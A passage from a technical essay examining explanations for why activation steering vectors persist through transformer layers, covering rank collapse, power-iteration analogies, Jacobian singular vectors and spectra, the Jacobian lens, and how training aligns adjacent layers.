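Mixing between tokens is only part of the cause of rank collapse. *Mind the Gap* (2024) replaced the attention matrix with the identity, so that tokens exchanged no information, and the rank still fell with depth. A long product of matrices stretches some directions far more than others, so even tokens that don't interact end up pointing the same way. This is the part of rank collapse that resembles power iteration. Li and Altafini add a prediction of which vector the tokens collapse to.

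Whether collapse happens depends on the weights. *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing* (2024) studied a simplified layer with a fixed attention matrix and one matrix for the value and output weights. The eigenvalues of the whole update are 1 + λμ, where λ is an eigenvalue of the weights and μ is an eigenvalue of the attention matrix. Attention weights sum to 1 for each token, so one μ is always 1, and it belongs to the pattern in which all tokens are equal. Suppose a pattern in which the tokens differ has μ = 0.2. If λ = 3, the equal pattern grows by a factor of 4 and the other by 1.6, so the equal pattern comes to dominate and the tokens merge. If the weights' only eigenvalue is −0.5, the factors are 0.5 and 0.9, so the differences between tokens come to dominate instead. Theorem 1 assumes that λ₁ is positive, which rules out the second case.

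Results for attention with normalization are also mixed. *Linear Algebra Foundations of Efficient Attention* describes a 2024 result that attention with LayerNorm can settle at any rank from 1 to the maximum. *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026) adds that the same work proved exponential rank collapse for certain classes of value matrices.

The assumption of uniform attention looks doubtful for networks that work well. *Force without transmission* (2026) measured attention with normalized entropy, which is 1 when a token attends to all tokens equally and 0 when it attends to only one. It was between 0.94 and 0.99 in networks that had collapsed during training, and between 0.65 and 0.69 in healthy networks. None of the collapsed networks recovered in 4,000 steps of further training alone. A useful network therefore has to avoid the uniform attention that would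 make a layer act exactly like a step of power iteration.

*transformers resist their own architecture*, a forum post about experiments on GPT-2, similarly argues that the architecture pushes tokens to cluster and then collapse, and that training produces weights that counteract this. If so, the trained weights partly cancel the tendency toward power iteration, which makes it a poor basis for a steering method.

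### A model whose layers share their weights

ALBERT is a variant of BERT in which every layer has the same weights, so it comes closer to the conditions of Theorem 1 than most real models do. Li and Altafini took the attention weights of four versions, left out the MLPs, set η to 1 and rescaled every token to length 1 after each layer. They used groups of ten tokens drawn at random from a normal distribution instead of text. F isn't symmetric in these models, so the simulations also test whether the result extends beyond the theorem.

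The two largest eigenvalues in ALBERT-base are 3.8624 and 3.7738, so each layer multiplies the component along v₁ by 4.8624 and the component along the second eigenvector, v₂, by 4.7738. The ratio of the first component to the second therefore grows by a factor of 4.8624/4.7738, or about 1.019, per layer. This compounds to 1.25 over the model's 12 layers and to 3.0 over 60 layers. Near v₁, by contrast, the differences between tokens should shrink almost fivefold at every layer.

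The simulations fit these numbers. The tokens merged quickly, and after 12 layers most of them lay close to the plane of v₁ and v₂. They were spread widely within that plane, with only a modest excess near v₁ and −v₁. When Li and Altafini extended the network to 60 identical layers, the tokens typically aligned with v₁. Power iteration therefore describes the simplified ALBERT-base well, but the real model has only a fifth of the layers needed for this alignment.

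The correlation between v₁ and v₂ is 0.98, which, read as a cosine, puts them only 11.5 degrees apart. It still matters which one dominates, because two nearly parallel vectors span a whole plane, and a token can lie anywhere in it. If a token in that plane starts at 45 degrees from v₁, on the same side as v₂, repeated multiplication by I + F turns it away from both vectors and toward −v₁. Its cosine with v₁ falls from 0.71 to 0.03 after 12 layers and reaches −0.99 after 60. For a token that starts at right angles to v₁, the cosine reaches −0.77 after 12 layers. At the depth of the real model, tokens with different starting points therefore still differ widely in their alignment with v₁, and some are less aligned with it than they were at the start.

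ALBERT-large has 24 layers and top eigenvalues of 2.0674 and 1.9586. The relative gain is 1.037 per layer, or 2.4 over the full depth, and the tokens gathered more clearly around v₁ and −v₁ than in ALBERT-base. Li and Altafini attribute this to the greater depth. The larger gain per layer must also contribute, since it would compound to 1.54 in 12 layers, compared with 1.25 for ALBERT-base. The most negative eigenvalue, −2.1455, is larger in magnitude than λ₁, but the tokens still turned toward v₁, as the theory predicts for a network with residual connections.

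The two largest versions have complex top eigenvalues: 1.5489 ± 0.0598i in ALBERT-xlarge and 3.5963 ± 0.1512i in ALBERT-xxlarge. The imaginary parts are so small that a full turn in the corresponding plane would take about 270 layers in the first and 190 in the second. Nearly all tokens reached the plane within ALBERT-xlarge's 24 layers. ALBERT-xxlarge's 12 layers were too few for this, but adding layers improved the alignment.

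### Models whose layers differ

In most transformers, each layer has its own weights and therefore its own F and v₁. One layer turns the tokens toward its top eigenvector, and the next turns them toward another, so the small gains don't compound. Li and Altafini tested whether each layer still acts like a single step of power iteration on its own matrix. They ran at least 10,000 random tokens through simplified versions of nine models from the BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo families and computed three statistics for every layer:

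- γ is the average absolute correlation between the tokens and the layer's v₁ after the layer.
- ψ is the average change in that correlation across the layer.
- ρ is the share of tokens for which the correlation rises.

In almost every layer, ψ was positive and ρ was above one half. The rise was also usually larger than the average rise for all eigenvectors of the same matrix. But γ stayed low in all three families and did not grow with depth.

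The statistic ρ can make a very weak effect look strong, because it ignores the size of the change. If every token's correlation with v₁ rose from 0.016 to 0.020, ρ would be 100%, though the tokens would still be almost perpendicular to v₁. The algebra also predicts roughly this kind of small rise for any matrix with a clearly positive top eigenvalue, trained or not, since adding Fm strengthens the component along v₁ more than the others. The result confirms that attention's uneven weights don't destroy the effect, but it isn't evidence that training has given v₁ a special role.

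Alignment stays low partly because the spectral gaps are tiny. In most layers, the top eigenvalue is barely larger than the next, so the layer amplifies several directions almost equally. The fourth layer of GPT-Neo-2.7B is an exception that supports this explanation. It has a gap of more than 5, and its γ is among the highest that Li and Altafini measured.

Li and Altafini also looked for a direction that emerges over the whole stack of layers, because long products of random matrices can, under certain conditions, develop stable directions of growth even though every matrix is different. They multiplied the layer matrices together up to each depth and compared the tokens with the product's top eigenvector, but found no clear trend in most models.

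This test isn't decisive, because it multiplies the matrices F without the identity that represents the residual connection. Suppose two layers have the same F, with eigenvalue −2 along one axis and 0.5 along another. The product of the two matrices has eigenvalues 4 and 0.25, so it favours the first axis. But the tokens pass through I + F twice, which multiplies their components by 1 along the first axis and 2.25 along the second, so the full layers favour the second axis. A negative result for the product of the F matrices therefore doesn't rule out a common direction in the full layers, which has to be tested using their Jacobians.

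### Restoring what the model leaves out

In models such as GPT-2, the MLPs hold about two thirds of each layer's weights. When Li and Altafini restored them, along with the real embedding layer and the original normalization, all three statistics got worse in ALBERT and in the models whose layers differ from one another. The tokens still converged, but to a different direction than predicted. Li and Altafini attribute this to the MLPs, which bend the space of activations at every layer. This is a serious failure for steering, because the direction was the new part of the prediction.

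The simplified model also rescales the residual stream itself after every attention step, which GPT-2 and GPT-Neo don't do. If all tokens equal h and normalization sets the length of attention's input to a constant c, the real attention step is

h′ = (I + (c/‖h‖)F)h

where ‖h‖ is the length of h. The ratio c/‖h‖ plays the role of η, so the step gets smaller as the stream gets longer. With ALBERT-base's eigenvalues, reducing η from 1 to 0.1 would lower the relative gain from 1.019 to 1.006 per layer, or from 1.25 to 1.08 over 12 layers. The stream does grow with depth in such models, so later layers turn it more slowly than the simulations at η = 1 imply. BERT and ALBERT normalize the stream itself, and the simplified model suits them better.

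### What convergence would do to a steering vector

Even if the argument held in full, it wouldn't show that steering vectors persist, because power iteration converges to the same direction from almost any starting point. If someone adds a steering vector and the later layers then move every token's activation to v₁, the displacement between the steered and unsteered runs vanishes.

The rates near v₁ determine how fast this would happen. Suppose F is symmetric with ALBERT-base's two largest eigenvalues, and the operator adds the same small vector to all tokens. If the vector lies along v₂, 80% of the displacement remains after 12 layers. If it lies along an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0, the displacement shrinks almost fivefold at each layer, and less than one part in a hundred million remains after 12. If it lies along v₁, it only lengthens the tokens, and the normalization removes it at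 once. The only possible lasting effect is a change of sign, which happens when a large enough vector pushes the tokens from the region that leads to v₁ into the region that leads to −v₁.

A displacement along v₁ can grow while the tokens are still far from v₁, as they are in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo. But the spectral gaps in those models are small, so a layer amplifies v₁ only slightly more than the next few eigenvectors, and the next layer amplifies a different direction most. The measured eigenvalues therefore give little reason to expect one steering vector to persist much better than another. They also can't explain why a difference in means should work as a steering vector, since it is computed without F.

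### Steering by editing the last layer

Li and Altafini propose a different way to steer, which follows from their point about spectral gaps. If the existing gaps are too small to align the tokens with anything, one can create a large gap by changing the weights. They add a matrix of rank one to the last layer's F:

F_new = F + σ w uᵀ

Here w is the direction the operator wants, u is a second vector the operator chooses, and σ is a number much larger than F's top eigenvalue. The matrix w uᵀ maps any vector x to (u·x)w. If u·w = 1, the new matrix F + σ w uᵀ has a top eigenvalue of about σ, with an eigenvector close to w. The edit produces this matrix by adding σ w uᵀ times the inverse of the stacked value matrix to the output matrix, leaving the value matrices unchanged. If w and u are the right and left eigenvectors for an existing eigenvalue of F, the edit raises that eigenvalue by σ and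 leaves the others unchanged.

The edit produced near-perfect alignment with w in all nine models with different layers, and the new spectral gaps ranged from about 10 to 1,000. Alignment here means a high correlation between the tokens and w. The simulations again left out the MLPs and started from random tokens. Li and Altafini suggest handling the last MLP by approximately inverting it and choosing w accordingly. They also suggest that a smaller σ would give milder steering.

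To see what the edit does in a small example, suppose all tokens equal (1, 0), η is 1, and F has eigenvalues 1 and 0.5 along the two axes. The unedited layer then produces (2, 0) before rescaling. Let w and u both be (0.6, 0.8), and let σ be 100. The dot product u·x is 0.6, so the edit adds 60w, or (36, 48), and the result is (38, 48). Its cosine with w is 0.9997. Adding (36, 48) directly to the unedited activation gives the same result, so the edit is a form of activation steering at the last layer, with a very large vector whose strength depends on the input.

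The sign of the edit also depends on the input. If the tokens equal (0, −1), u·x is −0.8, so the edit adds −80w, and the cosine with w is −0.9999. Because the reported alignment uses absolute values, this case scores as a success, even though someone who wants a more formal answer would get an equally large push toward informality. Ordinary steering avoids the problem because the operator fixes the sign of α.

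Near-perfect alignment erases the prompt's influence, as ordinary steering does at extreme strength. The model can then produce little more than two sets of predictions, one for w and one for −w.

Li and Altafini present the edit as an application of the power-method analogy, and it does confirm that a large spectral gap aligns tokens with the top eigenvector. But the edit itself creates that gap. An ordinary steering vector doesn't change any F, and the gap is tiny in most of the layers they measured. The edit also acts at the last layer, so the vector only has to persist through the final MLP, which the simulations omit. The edit therefore provides no evidence that a vector added in the middle of a network works because of a dominant eigenvector that was already present.

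## The singular-vector argument: what a stack of layers stretches

Power iteration needs one matrix that acts again and again. A vector added at layer 15 of a 28-layer model instead passes through thirteen different layers, once each. Each layer multiplies a small displacement by its own I + J, so three layers together multiply it by

P = (I + J₃)(I + J₂)(I + J₁)

This product is the Jacobian of the whole computation between the two depths. Unlike the product Li and Altafini tested, it keeps the identity matrices that represent the residual connection, and each J covers the MLP and normalization as well as attention.

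An eigenvector of P is a displacement that reaches the later layer pointing along the same line as before. But P acts only once, so nothing pulls other displacements toward its top eigenvector. Their growth depends on the singular values and vectors of P. With singular values σᵢ, input singular vectors aᵢ and output singular vectors bᵢ, a displacement δ arrives as

Pδ = σ₁(a₁·δ)b₁ + σ₂(a₂·δ)b₂ + …

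The most amplified displacement, a₁, grows by a factor of σ₁ and comes out pointing along b₁. This output direction may be unrelated to a₁, as with the earlier matrix B.

If σ₁ is much larger than the other singular values, many displacements end up pointing close to b₁. Suppose σ₁ is 20 and the others are all 1. A displacement of length 1 that has a cosine of 0.3 with a₁ arrives with 6 along b₁ and 0.95 in other directions, so its cosine with b₁ is 0.99. That would explain how steering vectors reach the output, but if the vectors for formality and refusal both had such a component, they would arrive pointing almost the same way, even though they change behaviour differently. In 4,096 dimensions, a random vector typically has a cosine of only 0.016 with a₁. It would arrive with 0.3 along b₁ and about 1 in other directions, so the dominant direction would contribute little to its effect. Some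 researchers steer with a₁ itself, but a difference in means is computed without reference to a₁.

### Growth that the eigenvalues don't show

The matrix with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.4) has eigenvalues 0.5 and 0.4, so repeated multiplication eventually shrinks every vector toward zero. But the first multiplication sends (0, 1) to (10, 0.4), which is about ten times as long. The next five give lengths of 9.0, 6.1, 3.7, 2.1 and 1.2, and the seventh is the first to make the vector shorter than it was at the start. Eigenvalues describe only the long run, but in a network with a few dozen layers, the first few steps matter a great deal.

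The growth comes from the small angle between the eigenvectors, (1, 0) and (100, −1), which are 0.6 degrees apart. The vector (0, 1) is (100, 0) minus (100, −1), two long vectors that almost cancel. Multiplication shrinks them by different amounts, to (50, 0) and (40, −0.4), so their difference grows to (10, 0.4). A matrix is called normal if it has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors, and non-normal otherwise. A normal matrix can't produce this growth, because its singular values are the absolute values of its eigenvalues.

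The displacement grows about tenfold, from (0, 1) to (10, 0.4), and turns almost 90 degrees (the cosine between the two vectors is 0.04). Strong amplification is therefore no evidence that a displacement keeps its direction.

### Strong layers that cancel

Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate of a displacement and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a top singular value of 2, but together they leave every displacement unchanged. Two copies of the first layer would quadruple the first coordinate. So we can't infer a dominant direction for the stack from how strongly each layer stretches displacements.

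The Lyapunov exponent is the standard measure in dynamical systems of how fast small differences grow over many steps. It describes growth over infinitely many steps, so researchers use the finite-time version for networks, (1/K) log σ₁(P), where K is the number of layers. An exponent of 0.5 means the most amplified displacement grows by an average factor of e^0.5, or about 1.65, per layer.

Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, compares the growth over the whole stack with what the layers could achieve if their stretching lined up perfectly:

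κ = log σ₁(P) / (sum of log σ₁ over the individual layers)

Farid calls κ the coherence. It is 0 for the two layers that cancel and 1 for two copies of the same one.

### Residual Alignment in image classifiers

The best evidence for layers that stretch the same directions comes from image classifiers. Li and Papyan (2024), in *Residual Alignment*, trained residual networks on five image datasets and computed J for each block, leaving out the identity. After training, each block's top input and output singular vectors matched each other and those of other blocks, which they did not do at initialization. There were at most as many shared directions as image classes, and training on more classes aligned more directions.

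In a 16-block network, the top singular value was close to 1/i for the i-th block after the alignment began. A displacement along a shared direction therefore doubles in the first of these blocks, grows by a half in the second and by a third in the third, so a length of 1 becomes 2, then 3, then 4. A displacement perpendicular to all the shared directions passes through unchanged. Every block amplifies the same direction without turning it, which is almost exactly what a theory of persistent directions requires. This growth also accounts for Li and Papyan's finding that the activations of a single image are equally spaced along a line as they move through the blocks.

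The alignment disappeared in networks trained without skip connections. For two-class problems, Li and Papyan also analysed a simplified model in which training chooses each J directly, with a penalty on the squares of its entries. They proved that one of the best solutions uses the same direction in every layer. Quadrupling a displacement in one layer requires J to add three times the displacement, for a penalty of 9, whereas two aligned layers can each double it for a total penalty of 2.

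They used a strong penalty of this kind in their experiments, which they say strengthens the alignment, and they didn't test transformers. A limit set by the number of classes also barely constrains a language model, because it chooses among tens of thousands of tokens and has only a few thousand dimensions.

### What training does to the layers of language models

Farid measured the same kind of stretching in two Pythia models, one with 70 million parameters and 6 layers and the other with 160 million parameters and 12 layers. Pythia is a family of small language models with public checkpoints from throughout training. Farid treated the activations of all 16 tokens in a text as one long vector, so the measurements include the effects tokens have on each other through attention.

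| | 70M, start of training | 70M, end | 160M, start of training | 160M, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean log stretch per layer, beyond the growth of the stream | 0.75 | 2.32 | 0.59 | 2.17 |
| Finite-time exponent of the whole stack | 0.87 | about 1.1 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Coherence κ | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.22 |

Training made the individual layers much more sensitive but changed the sensitivity of the whole stack far less. For the trained 160M model, these figures imply that a typical layer stretches its top direction about fourteenfold. If twelve such layers were perfectly aligned, they would multiply a displacement by tens of trillions. The actual stack multiplies its most amplified displacement by about a thousand, and part of that reflects the growth of the residual stream.

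*Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) examined the parts of a layer separately and found that attention and the MLP expand small differences, while normalization and the residual connection counteract this. This may help explain how such sensitive layers can form a fairly stable stack, though Farid's results also require the layers to stretch different directions. Farid used only eight prompts, and whether larger models follow the same pattern is unknown.

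### The spectra of three large models

In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) computed the Jacobian of every layer in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B, using the last tokens of 1,000 Wikipedia passages. They included the residual connection, so their matrices correspond to I + J. They also examined an untrained copy of OLMo to separate the effects of training from those of the architecture.

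About 98% of the eigenvalues came in complex pairs, and each pair rotates a plane while stretching or shrinking it. Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that trained transformers route information through rotations at every depth. The percentage alone is weak evidence for this. A random matrix of Llama's size with independent, normally distributed entries has about 51 real eigenvalues on average, so nearly 99% of its eigenvalues are complex too.

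Their measure of self-alignment is more informative about steering. It compares the 64 input directions that a layer stretches most with the 64 output directions it maps them to. It equals 1 if the two sets span the same space and about 0.016 if they are unrelated. In Llama it rose from 0.04 near the start of the network to 0.70 near the end. Early layers map the directions they amplify into a different space, as the matrix B did in the earlier example, whereas late layers largely map them back into the same space.

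The residual connection accounts for much of the difference. When Fernando and Guitchounts subtracted the identity from the Jacobian, self-alignment stayed below about 0.20 in every layer. The symmetry of the late layers came from the identity's growing share of the whole Jacobian rather than from what attention and the MLP computed. In untrained OLMo, self-alignment was 0.95 in the middle layers and 0.98 in the late ones. Training lowered these to 0.65 and 0.86, so OLMo's layers turned directions more after training than before it.

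Fernando and Guitchounts also checked whether the directions one layer writes most strongly match those the next layer amplifies most. The overlap was at or near chance in all three models, and it was already at that level in untrained OLMo.

### A bottleneck, and what its width means

Despite this lack of coordination, the product of all the layers stretches some directions much more than others. Fernando and Guitchounts measure this with the effective rank, which counts singular values according to their share of the total. It equals exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ), where pᵢ is the square of the singular value σᵢ divided by the sum of all the squares. Two equal singular values give an effective rank of 2, while values of 10 and 1 give 1.06.

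In Llama, the effective rank was about 436 for the last layer alone and 6.7 for the whole stack. In Gemma, it was 5.9 for the whole stack. Training reduced OLMo's effective rank from about 326 to about 42, so training created much of the bottleneck. The paper describes this fall as two orders of magnitude, but these figures give a factor of about eight.

Fernando and Guitchounts infer that only about seven of Llama's 4,096 input directions survive to the end. The effective rank doesn't support such a strong conclusion, because it measures how unequal the singular values are. If a stack stretched one direction a hundredfold and passed the other 4,095 through unchanged, its effective rank would be about 20, even though no direction was lost. A steering vector outside the seven leading directions could reach the end at full length and still affect the output. The steepest narrowing also happened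 in the early layers, and people usually steer after those.

The researchers split each Jacobian into its eigenvalues and a non-normal part to find the cause of the bottleneck. In the matrix with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.4), the non-normal part is the 10. Removing it eliminates the tenfold stretch but leaves both eigenvalues unchanged. Removing this part from every layer of Llama raised the effective rank of the stack from 7.1 to 45.4, and doubling it lowered the rank to 2.5. The other two trained models followed the same pattern, while untrained OLMo hardly changed. This is a serious problem for theories based on eigenvalues, because what the stack amplifies can change even when every layer's eigenvalues stay the same.

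The calculations ran each layer on the last token alone, so attention had no other tokens to attend to, and the Jacobians omit the effect of a steered token on later ones. People often steer all the tokens of a prompt, and some of the effect of steering may come from earlier tokens influencing later ones through attention.

### Which findings are compatible

Farid's falling coherence is compatible with the learned bottleneck. The first suggests that layers work against each other and the second that they jointly favour a few directions, but unaligned layers can still produce a narrow product. Suppose two matrices each stretch one direction fourteenfold and send everything else to zero, and the cosine between the first matrix's output direction and the second's input direction is 0.1. Their product stretches by 14 × 14 × 0.1, or about 20, instead of the 196 it would reach if those directions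 were aligned. The coherence is only 0.56, but the product still has rank one. Real layers pass on many directions, so the narrowing is more gradual, but misalignment still reduces the total stretch without making the singular values equal.

The two studies' results also differ at the start of training, when Farid measured moderate coherence and Fernando and Guitchounts already found alignment near chance. Farid's coherence measure concerns the single most amplified displacement and depends on how much each layer stretches it, while Fernando and Guitchounts's alignment score compares sets of 64 directions and doesn't account for the amount of stretching.

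Residual Alignment, however, doesn't seem to describe these language models. In the image classifiers, a block returned a displacement along the direction it came from, and the next block amplified that same direction. The large language models show little of either effect once one subtracts the identity or compares adjacent layers. The architectures and tasks differ, so the results are compatible, but the classifier results can't serve as evidence that a steering vector persists in Llama.

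The singular-vector argument therefore explains amplification better than persistence. The layers of a language model may greatly amplify a small displacement and carry it to the output, but they may also change its direction. To find its effect on the logits, one has to compare b₁, or whichever output directions it reaches, with the rows of the unembedding.

### Does one linear map serve many prompts?

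Steering typically adds the same vector for every prompt, but the Jacobian changes with the activation. The singular-vector argument therefore holds only if the Jacobians for different prompts have similar singular vectors.

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, holds selected nonlinear parts of a network fixed at the values they take on a single prompt. The resulting linear map reproduces the model's output on that prompt almost exactly. It spans very few dimensions, and many of its largest singular vectors correspond to words related to the most likely next token.

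But a linear map can reproduce an output exactly and still mispredict how it changes. The earlier toy layer added x² to the second coordinate. If we write x² as x times x and freeze the first factor at its current value of 1, we get a linear map that returns exactly the right output. When the input changes by 0.1, that map predicts a response of 0.1, while the true response is 0.21. Golden's map can therefore show what an output is made of, but we need the ordinary Jacobian to reason about steering.

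Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) compared ordinary Jacobians across prompts in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*. They computed 50 Jacobians at each layer of Gemma-2-2B and scored every pair by the overlap of their leading output singular vectors, weighted by the singular values, with 1 meaning a perfect match. For prompts about different concepts, scores reached about 0.8 in the early and late layers but were lower in the middle. Jacobians from prompts about a single concept agreed more consistently, with scores of around 0.5 in the middle layers. Three other models gave similar results. When they mixed code with Japanese or adversarial prompts, similarity between the groups was weaker but still substantial.

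The score compares only output directions, which limits what it can show about steering. Suppose a layer maps (1, 0) to (3, 0) and (0, 1) to zero on one prompt, but maps (0, 1) to (3, 0) and (1, 0) to zero on another. The two Jacobians get a perfect score of 1, but a steering vector along (1, 0) works only on the first prompt. High scores are therefore consistent with one linear map for many prompts but don't establish it. The lowest scores also come from the middle layers, where people most often steer.

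### Steering with a controller built from Jacobians

Skifstad and colleagues used this similarity to build a steering method that adds a vector at every layer. It computes the vectors with the linear quadratic regulator, a standard control-engineering tool that balances closeness to a target against the size of the interventions.

Suppose the operator wants a displacement of 4 after two layers, the second of which doubles its input, and wants to keep the sum of the squared lengths of the additions as small as possible. Adding 4 after the second layer gives a sum of 16, and adding 2 before it gives 4. The smallest possible sum is 3.2, which comes from adding 1.6 before the second layer and 0.8 after it. Finding this solution requires knowing in advance that the second layer doubles its input. In a real network, the Jacobians provide this information.

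The method first computes a difference in means at each layer and sets a target for how far the activation should extend along it. When the model runs, the controller measures the shortfall and adds

(target − current value) × Kv

where v is the difference in means scaled to length 1, and K is a matrix that the researchers compute in advance from the layers' Jacobians. They compute each K only once, at the average activation of examples with the desired trait, and reuse it for every prompt. The method therefore relies directly on the assumption that Jacobians vary little between prompts.

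It reduced the share of toxic continuations from 5.14% to 0.12% in Llama-3-8B. In Qwen-2.5-14B, a combined score for truthful and informative answers rose from 53 to 76, but accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 79% to 72%.

Skifstad and colleagues also tested a simpler controller with the same targets but no Jacobians. The regulator did better in the main toxicity experiments, where the simpler controller left 0.66% of Llama-3-8B's continuations toxic. On a harder set of prompts, the simpler controller often did better at moderate strengths. In Gemma-2-2B, it lowered toxicity from 33% to 4.5% at a setting where the regulator lowered it only to 12.4%. The regulator did better at high strengths, where the simpler controller's text tended to become incoherent. Much of the method's success may therefore come from measuring and correcting the activation at every layer.

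The researchers also proved a bound on how far the steered activations can stray from their targets. The error from each layer's nonlinearity grows with the square of the deviation. The measured errors stayed within the bound, although the researchers had to estimate its constants from sampled runs. These results don't show that a vector added once would persist, because the controller can correct the activation again at each layer.

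### Why averaging can mislead

If the Jacobians of different prompts disagree, averaging them may not help. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) warn that "an average Jacobian has no reason to behave like any of its elements". Its singular vectors can differ grossly from those of the individual Jacobians. To show how the average can differ from the Jacobians of individual prompts, they plotted the leading singular values of Jacobians computed from the middle layer to the output in four open models.

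For example, suppose a displacement of (1, 0) becomes (10, 0) on one prompt and (−10, 0) on another, while (0, 1) becomes (0, 2) on both. The most amplified direction on each prompt is (1, 0). In the average Jacobian, the opposite responses cancel, so the top direction is (0, 1). The individual Jacobians would still get a perfect score of 1 on Skifstad and colleagues' measure, because it ignores signs. The two papers' findings are therefore compatible. Small disagreements between single layers can also build up over half a network.

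A steering vector along (1, 0) would push the output in opposite directions on the two prompts. This may be one reason Braun and colleagues saw many samples shift against the intended direction, though nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

Ostrow and colleagues derived what the average selects instead. Its top singular value is the largest value, over all input directions v of length 1, of

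(size of the response to v) × (consistency across positions) × (consistency across contexts)

The size is the average length of the response. The two consistencies lie between 0 and 1 and measure how much of that response remains after averaging over later token positions and over different texts. In the example, (1, 0) has size 10 but a consistency across contexts of 0, while (0, 1) has size 2 and a consistency of 1. This makes (0, 1) more useful for steering with one fixed vector, even though it is not dominant on any prompt.

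In the four models, the directions that ranked highest in the averaged Jacobian had larger and more consistent effects than random directions. Ostrow and colleagues also proved that such a direction can account for an arbitrarily small or large share of the variation in the activations. Finding the directions in which activations vary most is therefore not enough to identify the ones that later layers amplify.

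### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens to read the content of an activation in words. For each layer, they compute how a small change to one token's activation affects the final activations of that token and all later ones. They then average these Jacobians over token positions and 1,000 prompts. The result is one matrix per layer, P̄, which stands in for all the layers that follow:

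lens(h) = softmax(Unembedding × Norm(P̄h))

The output is a ranked list of the words that the activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the Jacobian across prompts to isolate the general tendency to talk about a concept, which a single prompt's Jacobian mixes with the particular use that prompt makes of the concept. When they asked the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five while introspecting, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. In roughly the first third of the network, the lens's readings were mostly uninterpretable.

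Multiplying a token's unembedding row by P̄ gives that token's lens vector. Adding a small amount of this vector to the activation raises the token's score on average, ignoring the final normalization. Ostrow and colleagues show that each lens vector is a mixture of P̄'s input singular vectors, each weighted by its singular value and by how well its output direction matches the token. Different tokens get different mixtures, so the lens can link many concepts to the output without a single dominant direction. This account therefore fits steering better than one based on a₁ alone.

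The logit lens, an older method, applies the unembedding directly to a middle layer's activation, which amounts to replacing P̄ with the identity. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, written at Anthropic's request, reports that versions of the Jacobian lens that ignore later tokens score only mildly better than the logit lens, and that most of the improvement comes from including those tokens. This suggests that much of a direction's effect on the output passes through attention to later positions, which single-token Jacobians leave out.

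The review also explains why a Jacobian gives a cleaner reading of activations than a regression fitted between layers. A regression captures everything that tends to accompany a concept, including what later layers infer from it, while a Jacobian describes a change too small to trigger those inferences. This property is a limitation for steering, because steering vectors make sizable changes that may well trigger them. The reviewer expects the lens's errors to matter more for interventions than for reading, since strengthening an imperfect lens vector also strengthens its error.

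## Why training aligns adjacent layers

In Li and Papyan's image classifiers, different blocks stretched unrelated directions before training and similar directions afterwards. Training can therefore create a direction that many layers share. If it does so in language models, steering might be able to use that direction at many depths.

### Alignment in deep linear networks

In *Gradient descent aligns the layers of deep linear networks*, Ji and Telgarsky (2018) studied networks that multiply the input by one weight matrix after another, with no activation functions or residual connections. Each network has a single output, whose sign sorts inputs into two classes. Assuming a linear rule can separate the classes perfectly, they proved that training drives every weight matrix toward rank one and aligns each layer's top output singular vector with the next layer's top input singular vector.

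The proof uses the fact that W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂ stays constant during training if the training steps are very small. Here W₁ and W₂ are the weight matrices of two adjacent layers, and ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to W₂W₁. The gradient is then W₂ᵀG for W₁ and GW₁ᵀ for W₂. Multiplying the first by W₁ᵀ on the right and the second by W₂ᵀ on the left gives W₂ᵀGW₁ᵀ in both cases, so W₁W₁ᵀ and W₂ᵀW₂ change at the same rate.

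The loss approaches zero only as the weights grow without limit, so the fixed difference between W₁W₁ᵀ and W₂ᵀW₂ eventually becomes negligible by comparison. The eigenvectors of W₁W₁ᵀ are the output singular vectors of W₁, and those of W₂ᵀW₂ are the input singular vectors of W₂, so the top output singular vectors of W₁ have to match the top input singular vectors of W₂. The last layer has a single row, so it has only one nonzero singular value, and this pushes the layers before it toward rank one as well.

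This is signal-flow alignment, and it doesn't imply geometric continuity. Suppose the first layer sends (1, 0) to (0, 3), the second sends (0, 1) to (3, 0), and both send everything perpendicular to their top input direction to zero. The first layer's output lies along the direction the second amplifies, so the alignment is 1. But the layers' top input directions are perpendicular, and so are their top output directions, so the continuity is 0. A signal along (1, 0) grows ninefold across the two layers and turns 90 degrees at each. The earlier example with matrix B showed the reverse, continuity without alignment.

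*Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) found similar alignment between adjacent parts of a small transformer. It compared the 11 leading directions that each part reads or writes, scoring identical sets as 1. The directions attention wrote closely matched those the MLP read (0.92), and the directions the MLP wrote closely matched those the unembedding read (0.89). But the directions the MLP read and those it wrote scored only 0.33 against each other, and random sets would score up to about 0.29, so the MLP moved information to different directions.

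### How residual connections make gradients similar

Jeong and colleagues explain continuity by starting from the backward pass, the stage of training that works out how the loss depends on each layer's activation. Let g(l) be the gradient of the loss with respect to h(l), and J the Jacobian of the layer's own output. Then

g(l) = g(l+1) + Jᵀg(l+1)

The first term comes from the residual connection, which copies the gradient backward just as it copies activations forward. If g(l+1) is (1, 0) and Jᵀ turns it into (0.1, 0.2), then g(l) is (1.1, 0.2), and the cosine between the two gradients is 0.98. Without the residual connection, g(l) would be (0.1, 0.2), and the cosine would be 0.45.

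These gradients are for activations, but training changes weights. Ruscio and Thompson (2026) connect the two in *The Geometry of Learning*. For one token, the gradient of a weight matrix is δaᵀ, where a is the matrix's input and δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to its output. If δ = (2, 0) and a = (1, 3), the weight gradient has rows (2, 6) and (0, 0). Its input singular vector points along a and its output singular vector along δ. When these weight gradients are summed over many tokens, the inputs a limit which input directions training can strengthen, and the gradients δ limit which output directions.

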